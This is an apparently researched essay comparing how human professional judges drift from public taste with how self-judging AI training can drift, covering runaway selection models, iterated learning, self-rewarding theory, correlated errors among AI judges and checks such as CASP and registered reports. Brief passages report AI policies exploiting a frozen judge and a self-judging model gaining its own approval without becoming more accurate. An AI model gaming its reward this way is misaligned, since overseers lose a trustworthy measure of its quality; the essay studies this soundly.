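The biologist Ronald Fisher wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which seem to make survival harder. He suggested that females at first prefer a trait because it gives males a small advantage and is one of the "conspicuous points which readily attract attention" (quoted in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*). Once the preference is common, males with the trait also do well simply because females prefer it.

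A female who chooses a male with a long tail tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who prefer them. The genes for the ornament and the preference therefore end up in the same animals. When long tails spread, the preference for them spreads too, and Fisher thought the two could evolve together at increasing speed.

Nobody could confirm this mathematically until Russell Lande's model of 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, explain how it works. Let $z$ be the average ornament and $y$ the average preference. Selection acts on the ornament with a total force $F$, and each generation

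$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2} G F, \qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2} B F,$$

where $G$ is the genetic variation in the ornament and $B$ measures how strongly the genes for ornament and preference go together. Nothing selects for the preference directly. It moves only because it travels with the ornament, and for every unit that the ornament changes, it changes by $B/G$.

In one version of the model, the force has two parts. Female choice pushes the ornament up with strength $b$, and survival pulls it back with strength $v$ toward the best value for staying alive, $\theta$:

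$$F = b\,y - v\,(z - \theta).$$

The two parts balance along a whole line, $z = \theta + (b/v)\,y$, so a population can settle with almost any preference and a matching ornament. To see whether it will stay there, suppose chance makes the average ornament one unit larger. Survival now pulls back by an extra $v$. The preference has also risen by $B/G$, which adds a push of $bB/G$. Runaway follows if the extra push is larger:

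$$\frac{B}{G}\,b > v,$$

which is the condition that *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives for Lande's model. With $b = 0.4$ and $v = 0.1$, for example, the threshold for $B/G$ is 0.25. At 0.5, the longer tail brings an extra push of 0.2 against an extra pull of 0.1, and tails keep growing. At 0.1, the extra push is only 0.04 and the population returns to the line.

Runaway therefore needs heritable variation in both the ornament and the preference, a strong enough link between them, and a weak enough pull from outside. It also helps if being choosy does little harm to survival or reproduction. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, simulated preferences and displays that did no such harm ran away consistently, up to a limit the researchers had imposed. In many models, a preference that does such harm replaces the line of possible outcomes with a single point, sometimes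 one with no exaggerated ornament. But Mead and Arnold point out that newer models allow runaway even when choosiness is harmful, and some produce endless cycles in which ornaments grow and shrink.

Runaway may also be uncommon. Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes could be usual in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values. When *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* checked Lande's condition in simulations, one model of mate choice never met it. A stable population can still end up with an arbitrary taste, because it may settle anywhere along the line and then wander along it by chance. *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes a proposal to make such models the default explanation, so that biologists would need evidence before concluding that an ornament signals quality. Critics of a profession's taste could reasonably ask for similar evidence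 that the taste tracks quality.

In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed a cultural version that doesn't depend on genes. People often copy those who seem successful, and they recognise success by a visible sign, such as a fashionable way of dressing or writing. They may copy both the sign and the habit of admiring it. People who display the sign more strongly then attract more imitators, who pass on both the display and the admiration. For example, a young architect might imitate an admired teacher's buildings and also learn to judge by the teacher's standards.

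To add runaway to the toy model, let the shift be a tenth of the judge's current distance from the audience, so that $s = 0.1j$. The distance is then multiplied by $1.1(1-c)$ each round. With 5% of lessons from the audience, it grows by 4.5% a round, and with 20% it shrinks by 12%. Below a threshold of about 9%, lessons from the audience slow the judge's drift but no longer limit how far it goes.

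### Learners taught by earlier learners

A closed group can also converge on a taste that its members already leaned toward. In research on iterated learning, each person in a chain learns from examples and then produces new examples for the next person. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of ideal learners who combine what they see with a prior, meaning how plausible they find each possibility before seeing any evidence. Wherever such a chain begins, it drifts toward the prior that its learners share.

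Suppose each learner has to decide whether good prose is plain or ornate, and starts by giving ornate a 70% chance. The teacher shows one example, which matches the teacher's view 80% of the time. An ornate example raises the learner's estimate for ornate to 90%, and a plain one lowers it to 37%. The learner adopts the ornate view with that probability and the plain view otherwise, then teaches the next learner.

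If the original teacher firmly believes in plain prose, the first learner has a 48% chance of preferring ornate prose. The chance rises to 63% for the second learner, 68% for the third and 69% for the fourth, then settles at 70%. More examples per lesson would slow the rise but not change the final percentage. If the learners started with an 85% leaning toward ornate prose and always adopted the likelier view, all of them would choose ornate, because a single plain example would not be enough to change their minds. So a shared leaning can become unanimous even when nobody in the chain is certain of it.

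Chains of people behave similarly. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains tended to end with a straight line sloping upward.

Hintze and colleagues built an equivalent chain from two AI models. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next text. They started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each at seven levels of randomness, which gave 700 chains of 100 rounds each. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with an empty, luxurious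 red room.

Most of the change happened early, and after about 20 rounds the size of each step levelled off. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made the chains vary more from step to step, but they ended in much the same groups.

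They then paired four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. Changing the describing model would therefore probably do more to keep such a chain on its subject than changing the image generator.

The loops fit the theory of iterated learning but test it only loosely. The models were frozen, so nothing in the chain learned. The researchers also did not measure the models' biases separately to see whether the chains ended there. The clustering method will divide any collection into groups, and some of the 12 groups it produced are broad, such as landscapes and animals. The word limit may also have sped up the loss of detail. More importantly for drift, neither model scored or rejected any pictures, so the chains lost their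 subjects through copying alone.

In the toy model, this kind of leaning makes the shift shrink as the judge approaches its own favourite. If that favourite is at 2 and the judge covers a tenth of the remaining distance each round, it settles at 2 with no outside lessons, at 1.3 when 5% of lessons come from outside, and at 0.6 when 20% do. Drift now has a limit even in a completely closed group, but the limit depends on what the members were inclined to like at the start.

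### Two filters in turn

Real systems often have more than one judge. A company chooses which outputs its model learns from, while the public chooses which to share, and some of the shared outputs end up in later training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated process. In each round, the company draws a pool of outputs and tends to select those it rates highly, using a rule based on the Bradley–Terry formula. The model trains on the selection. The public then filters the new model's outputs by its own ratings, and those it keeps join the training data.

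The long-run result depends on whether the two sides' favourites overlap. Suppose there are three kinds of content, A, B and C.

| Owner's favourites | Public's favourites | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A and B, in their original proportions |
| A and B | B and C | Only B |
| A and B | C, but B over A | Only B |

When the owner and the public agree completely, everything except their shared favourites quickly disappears. When they partly agree, content that only one side loves is lost. When they share no favourites, the owner decides what can survive and the public chooses among what is left.

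The owner's advantage in the last case depends on Falahati and colleagues' assumption that the next model reproduces the owner's selection exactly, while the public's choices only join the data for later. If both selections fed into the next model equally and the pools were large, each round would multiply an item's share by $e^{r_O + r_P}$, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the owner's and the public's ratings. The item with the highest combined rating would then win, regardless of who chose first. For example, an item that both sides rate 1.5 would beat the owner's favourite if the owner rated that favourite 2 and the public rated it 0. The outcome therefore depends on how much of each side's feedback reaches the model.

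Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the owner's and the public's favourites differ at all, no process of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- **Coverage:** content that is a favourite of only one side keeps a lasting share, and this holds for both sides.
- **Equal influence:** swapping the owner's and the public's ratings would leave the final result unchanged.
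- **Independence from the start:** the final result doesn't depend on what the first model happened to produce.

The theorem applies to this selection rule, not to every way of combining two groups' preferences. For example, a developer could keep both groups' favourites in the training data by reserving a fixed share for each.

Falahati and colleagues tested these dynamics by having simulated owners and publics filter GPT-2's text by length. When both preferred exactly four words, the responses reached that length within ten rounds. When the owner preferred three or four words and the public five or six, the responses settled at about four, the length in the owner's range closest to the public's. The test involved no people, and a preferred word count is far simpler than a taste in prose.

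Both sides' preferences also stay fixed as the outputs change, which Falahati and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This makes the model a poor description of a judge that retrains on its own verdicts, or of a public whose taste changes with what it sees. But the model does show a weakness in measuring drift on current outputs alone. When only B survives, the owner and the public have almost nothing left to disagree about, so a panel comparing the latest outputs would measure a gap close to zero, even though A and C, which many people may have liked, had vanished. A fixed set of older outputs would still show the disagreement.

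### Confidence without an audience

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic result, a mathematical guarantee that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. What the guarantee means depends on how they define the reward. In the 2024 experiments the model wrote out a mark for each answer. Here the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives the answer:

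$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

The model is therefore rewarded for saying what it was already likely to say. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that ties each new policy to the previous one, the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales, so likely answers become more likely. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42, but the model slightly favours 45. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities.

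| Answer | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (wrong) | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| 42 (right) | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| 40 (wrong) | 20% | 11% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

By the standard of the theorem, this is a success. It limits how often the final model gives its own favourite answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

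$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}})^{(T-1)/2}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of answer pairs per round, $T$ the number of rounds, $\gamma$ the smallest lead that a favourite answer has over the runner-up, and $p_{\min}$ the lowest probability that the model gives to a favourite answer in any round. For the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer, so it is large when those probabilities are low. With 10,000 pairs and a $p_{\min}$ of 1%, the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 each round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds raise the probability of the favourite answer in models where a single round would probably leave it low.

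The formula supports a weaker claim. Because $p_{\min}$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/p_{\min}$. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the constant term, so even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound.

The theorem does not include human preferences. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and describe them as making the model consistent with itself. They expect efficient learning to follow, but the quantity in the bound is still the model's confidence in its own favourite.

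Such training can still help people when the model's most likely answer is usually the one they would choose. Suppose this is true for 70% of prompts, but the model often gives less likely answers, so it gives people's preferred answer only half the time. Training it to almost always give its most likely answer would raise that figure to about 70% without any new human labels. The figure would go no higher, and on the other 30% of prompts the model would almost never give the preferred answer.

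The guarantee also doesn't directly apply to a model that writes out its marks, because a model can give a high mark to an answer it would rarely produce. Either way, someone still has to ask readers how often they would have chosen the answer the model favours.

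## Which conditions make drift likely, and do self-judging AI systems meet them?

Formal models show how a judge could drift, but not which real groups are at risk. The human cases suggest six conditions that might make drift more likely:

- producers judge one another
- their rewards don't depend on the audience
- quality is slow or costly to check
- established members train and select newcomers
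- novelty earns distinction
- the judges make the same mistakes

Each condition also has a counterexample, so none is enough by itself to cause drift. Most of the human studies measured disagreement only once, so they are weak evidence of what made it grow.

### Judging, paying, checking and teaching

Architects teach, review and publish other architects, and in Brown and Gifford's study, experienced architects' rankings of large buildings were almost unrelated to the public's. But natural scientists also work mainly for one another, and Kuhn thought this helped them solve problems faster. The difference is probably that experiments can show that a physicist's colleagues are wrong. Self-rewarding training relies on judgment by insiders more fully than any profession does, because the same model writes the answers and marks them.

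Medical research gives the best evidence that it matters who controls the rewards. When British health departments chose the questions, the trials covered many more kinds of treatment than when researchers chose them. Economics is a counterexample, because other disciplines have cited economists more and more since the 1990s, even though most academic economists don't depend on those disciplines for their salaries. In self-judged training, the reward doesn't depend on users. The company selling the model needs users, but a subscription payment doesn't show which answers a user liked.

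When quality is hard to check, bad work can go undetected for a long time. Leading psychology journals, for example, published many findings that other researchers later failed to reproduce. But work that takes a long time to check can still be good, and group theory did eventually prove useful. In AI training, quality is hard to check for stories and advice, but not for arithmetic or code that a program can test. Even an easy check helps only if it affects the reward, which it didn't in Zhou's self-rewarding loop.

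Teachers can pass on their taste, as at two British architecture schools whose students came to favour different styles. Such training does not always divide experts from the public. The French academies also trained painters, yet the crowds of 1863 mostly agreed with the Salon jury. In self-rewarding training, each model produces and marks the examples that train the next one, so these systems also meet the condition that judges train their successors.

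### Novelty and boredom

In *Aesthetic Evolution*, the psychologist Colin Martindale (1986) proposed that boredom drives artists toward ever greater novelty. He started from habituation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus is repeated. People tend to like works that arouse them moderately. As they get used to one kind of work, it arouses them less, so the next artist has to be more surprising to please them as much.

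Artists see more art than other people, and Martindale assumed they also like novelty more, so he expected art to change faster when artists ignore the public and work for each other. Newcomers don't reset the process, because they are always a small minority and have to catch up with people who are already bored.

He tested this on 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949, using about 3,000 words from each. An index of complexity and surprise, which included rare words and variation in phrase length, rose steadily over the whole period. The same index showed no trend in the *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle of events, between 1770 and 1970, so general changes in English probably didn't cause the rise. In a study of Italian painting, 51 untrained people rated later works higher for qualities such as tension and complexity.

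Musical themes by British, French and German composers became more complex and unusual over the centuries. Italian themes did too at first, but the trend later reversed. Martindale suggested that it reversed because later Italian composers wrote popular operas for a much larger audience. This explanation fits his theory, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

The poets are weaker evidence about isolation. If modern poets are more cut off from the public, their index should have risen faster, but it didn't. Martindale replied that their isolation may not have increased much. Publishers Weekly's *The Clockwork Muse*, a review of his later book, quotes his view that, with few exceptions, poetry "has always been written for other poets". If that is true, there is no earlier period of public poetry to compare with. He also measured the poems, not readers' reactions, so the rising index doesn't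 show that readers liked the poems less.

Other critics doubt the pattern is general. *exhausting art* (2010), a blog post, reports an analysis by the statistician Cosma Shalizi in which a parabola fitted smoothed random noise better than it fitted Martindale's data. The post also quotes the historian Joseph Levenson on Chinese painters, who kept honouring imitation for generations. Wang Hui readily wrote on a 1692 landscape that it was a copy of a copy of a Song dynasty original.

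Dickins (2009), in *Changes in Art*, rejected the comparison with biological evolution but kept part of its mechanism. He argued that if poets read only each other and reward novelty, they will develop codes that make sense to them but look peculiar to outsiders. Companies that sell pop songs discourage such codes because they need a large public to buy the songs. Novelty doesn't always lead art away from public taste, since Impressionism was new and eventually became popular.

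Self-judging models mostly don't meet this condition. A judge with frozen weights can't habituate, so it will score the thousandth story on a theme much as it scored the first. In TASTE, the models gave novelty almost no weight when they chose between research proposals, and majority-vote training rewards the most common answer. If AI judges drift, it seems more likely to be toward a formulaic style than an experimental one, unless developers add a reward for novelty.

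### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Judges who make the same mistakes can't correct one another. The architects who tried to predict lay ratings mostly went wrong in the same way. But a shared mistake doesn't always make judges' preferences differ from their audience's. The young Czech architects overestimated how much their taste differed from their peers', but still ranked houses much as their peers did.

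The effect of errors on AI training depends on whether they push the model in a common direction, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, showed for majority-vote training. A training step combines many prompts. Each prompt contributes an arrow that shows how to change the model's parameters, and the update is the sum of the arrows. Where the majority answer is wrong, the prompt contributes the wrong arrow. The majority-vote update is therefore

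$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_\perp,$$

where $G_{\text{correct}}$ is the update that correct labels would give, $s$ is the share of it that is lost, and $E_\perp$ is a sideways error. Losing some of the update mostly slows training down, but a sideways error sends it in a different direction.

Arrows that share a direction add up in proportion to their number. Arrows in unrelated directions mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Suppose a batch has $B$ prompts, a share $\varepsilon$ of them have wrong labels, and the error arrows are as long as the correct ones. Then the sideways error, as a fraction of the correct update, is

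$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\;\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}}.$$

Here $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the correct arrows of different prompts, and $\rho_e$ is the same for the errors. With 30% of labels wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, the formula gives:

| Prompts in the batch | Sideways error if errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Sideways error if errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
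|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors average out in a large enough batch, however frequent they are, but errors in the same direction leave a bias that more data of the same kind can't remove.

Wilson and colleagues took five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and computed the updates that majority-vote labels and correct labels would each produce from the same answers. They compared the directions of the updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for the noise from sampling prompts, the cosine between the two updates was between 0.997 and 1.013, which is indistinguishable from 1. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely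 on 82% of them because the effect of the other prompts outweighed that of the wrong label.

They then took accurate labels for one model's answers and flipped some of them. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct.

| Share of labels flipped | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine with the correct update, flips by rule |
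|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips made the update smaller without changing its direction. The same number of flips chosen by a rule turned it nearly perpendicular to its original direction, and slightly past perpendicular when the flip rate was 30%. The correction for noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.

A judge that favors short, tidy answers does so on every prompt, so its errors resemble the rule-based flips. This may be why Zhou's self-judging model gained approval without becoming more accurate, while majority-vote training improved accuracy for a time. But errors that share a direction can do little damage in a single step. An ordinary reward model's errors also shared a direction, yet its update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the correct update.

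Similar updates still produced different gains in accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each kind of label and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy of its majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with correct labels. In an earlier test, doubling the batch did not close the gap, so something other than the sideways error in each step must contribute. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs were far too short to reach the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after several hundred steps.

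### Whether several AI judges are several opinions

Even when a model's errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, many models can make the same errors, and a second judge then won't catch them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models were used as judges, they overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

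The effect on a panel can be severe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, so an error here means disagreeing with the majority of people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

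$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. By Kohli's estimate, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on such tasks. When all nine models agreed, they still disagreed with the human majority 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have done so about 0.02% of the time.

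Newer judges show the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a classifier called Jev with recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On all seven datasets graded on a scale, such as learners' essays and chatbot conversations, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some of the judges' shared disagreement with the human raters may come from unwritten conventions among those raters, since the judges usually graded more harshly.

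A majority vote among models can't produce a correct answer that none of them gives. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. A vote can also reject a correct answer that some models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

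Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. When Gorbett and colleagues paired open models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure,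 that share rose slightly.

Self-judging systems therefore clearly meet the condition of shared error, and replacing one AI judge with several only partly removes it.

| Condition | Human evidence | Counterexample | Does self-judged training meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers judge one another | Experienced architects | Natural scientists | Yes, fully when one model does both jobs |
| Rewards don't depend on the audience | British medical trials | Economics | Yes in training, though the company needs users |
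| Quality is slow or costly to check | Psychology | Group theory | For open-ended work |
| Incumbents train and select newcomers | Architecture schools | French academic painting | Yes |
| Novelty earns distinction | British poetry, with disputed statistics | Impressionism | Mostly no |
| Judges share the same errors | Architects predicting lay taste | Young Czech architects | Yes, even across companies |

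### Qualities that no one scores

Training can also change anything that a judge's standard leaves out. For example, reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but developers often reward only the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proved that under such a reward the working can move any distance from ordinary human language. Training on worked examples limits the distance, because the model has to imitate the working too.

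The proof shows only that language can drift. To see whether it does, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times each with each method. They then gave other models part of the working, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, the working was harder to follow after training on final answers than after training on worked examples, even between versions with similar accuracy. One Llama model confused the price of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

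Qwen's working stayed about as easy to follow as before. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller therefore think drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour.

After training on final answers in separate runs, Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble following each other's working. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, but the working may simply have become less clear, which would make it harder for any reader to follow.

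They also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their measure counts growing certainty about the answer as drift, even if the model's written reasoning stays readable.

Language drift isn't evaluative drift, since the check on the final answer never changes. But when a model marks stories or advice with a rubric, the policy can likewise change in ways the marks don't measure. If the rubric gives marks for accuracy and organisation but not warmth, the policy can become colder without losing marks.

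### How AI judges differ from professions

Ambition explains much of the drift in human professions. Painters want their peers' esteem, scientists need publications to get jobs, and a young architect has reasons to please a teacher. AI judges have no careers and no evident rivalry for status, so these explanations don't apply to them. But selection can cause drift without such motives, as it did in Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories, and AI training also selects whatever scores well.

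Copying could make AI judges more uniform than any profession. A profession has members who dissent, retire or were trained elsewhere, while a company can use one judge to evaluate millions of answers and repeat its mistakes across all of them. But copying also allows experiments that are impossible with people, such as training two copies of a judge, one with human labels and one without, and measuring how far their judgments diverge.

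Developers can also freeze a judge and use it later, so last year's model can score this year's answers. If training has gone wrong, they can return to an earlier version, whereas architects can't return to the taste they had before architecture school, and their profession can't unlearn a style. Even so, a policy can still learn to exploit a frozen judge, as Wang's experiments showed.

Self-judging models can change quickly, which makes drift harder for developers to catch. Architecture students take years to absorb their school's taste, which leaves time for clients and neighbours to object. In Zhou's experiment, the model's approval of its own answers jumped within two rounds of training. A yearly survey of users might detect a change in a profession while it was still under way, but a self-judging model could go through many rounds before the first survey results arrived.

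## What has kept human judges answerable to the people outside?

Several professions have tried to make their judges answer to something outside the profession. Protein modellers test their predictions against experimental results they haven't seen, psychologists repeat studies, and medical researchers use a list of questions that patients helped to write. Some of these checks clearly changed what people did, but there is little evidence either way for others.

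### Predicting structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, recall that misleading claims used to be published far more often in this field than in most others. In O'Neill (2005), *Prices for Ingenuity*, the biochemist David Baker said this happened because researchers were testing their methods on structures they already knew, which he compared to predicting yesterday's weather. He didn't think they were consciously cheating, because anyone clever who keeps adjusting a model will eventually reproduce a known answer. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of looking good on a test, a team that tries 50 versions has a 92% chance that at least one of them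 will.

In 1994 John Moult founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to remove the known answers. It runs every two years:

1. Laboratories that will soon release a protein's structure give the organisers its amino acid sequence.
2. The organisers publish the sequence, and modelling teams submit their predictions before the structure is public. In 2006 teams usually had three weeks, and automatic servers had 48 hours.
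3. Each team can submit up to five models of a protein but has to name the one it thinks is best. With five tries, the worthless method would look good at least once 23% of the time.
4. Independent assessors compare the models with the experiment. In 2006 they didn't learn which team had made which model until they had presented their results to each other and the organisers.

The main score, GDT_TS, lines up the model with the real structure and asks what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It averages the four percentages:

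$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8).$$

A model with 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of its amino acids within those distances scores 82.

Modellers vote on CASP's policies at each conference, but their votes can't change the protein structures against which their predictions are checked. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors can't compete in the parts they judge. They can add new measures, but where possible CASP also applies the previous round's criteria so that everyone can see the effect of the change. The organisers cancelled four of the 2006 targets after information about their structures got out early.

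Between 1994 and 2006, the GDT_TS of typical models based on a related protein roughly doubled. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 helped push the median of the best scores for single proteins above 90. Moult and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the early progress would have happened without CASP. Cases where CASP's results contradicted popular claims are better evidence that it works as a check. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 round, deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods, and almost every model was poor when no related structure was available to copy. These results contradicted earlier announcements that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA.

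The contest has drawbacks. It draws attention away from methods and towards results. When the organisers gave a day of the 2004 meeting to promising new methods, one modeller complained about having to hear "talks about things that don't work". Moult told O'Neill that staying out of CASP could hurt a researcher's chances of a grant, which put pressure on people to enter whether or not they thought it was a good idea. He also suspected that grant committees sometimes read too much into the results.

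Few fields could copy CASP, because it needs a steady supply of answers that nobody has seen yet. A similar contest for finding genes in DNA had no equally clear answer to score against.

### Replication and registered reports

Psychologists can check a finding by running the study again. The largest recent effort, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 across those fields. For 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, so a typical effect explained 1% of the variation instead of about 6%. Later papers did not do detectably better than earlier ones, so the results show no sign that a decade of growing concern about replicability had improved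 what journals published.

People can also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. The same project tried thirteen definitions, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to determine whether the replication succeeded.

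With registered reports, a journal decides whether to publish a study before the results are known. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. A disappointing result no longer prevents publication, so researchers have much less reason to hide or manipulate it.

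In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and checked whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. *Preregistration in practice* describes two looser comparisons, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, which also included studies whose plans no journal had reviewed.

| Comparison | Positive results with a registered plan | Positive results in other papers |
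|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues, all registered plans | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, all registered plans | 64% | 79% |

The 96% is hard to explain by honest reporting. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, honest reporting would produce that figure only if the studies had, on average, a 96% chance of detecting the effect. The studies in Smaldino and McElreath's reviews had a far lower chance of detecting small effects. Larger effects are easier to detect, but if almost all the effects in the literature had been large and real, psychology's findings would have replicated much better than they did.

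Part of the 52-point difference may come from which studies become registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for risky ideas, or for repeating findings they already doubt. Among the registered reports in Scheel's early version of the analysis, *Positive result rates in psychology*, 36% of replications and 54% of original studies had positive results. The difference between those two rates could be chance, and even 54% is far below the 96% for ordinary papers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, though matching can't prove that the format was the cause.

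*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The main drawback seems to be the time the process takes. According to *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*, researchers find it slow and need an editor's permission to change the plan even slightly.

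Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that the rest of the work is sound or that the question was worth asking. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on teams that reran the analyses in 64 articles from a leading journal's 2024 and 2025 volumes. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the more basic objection that a field could fill its journals with perfectly replicable findings that never add up to anything.

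### Research design in economics

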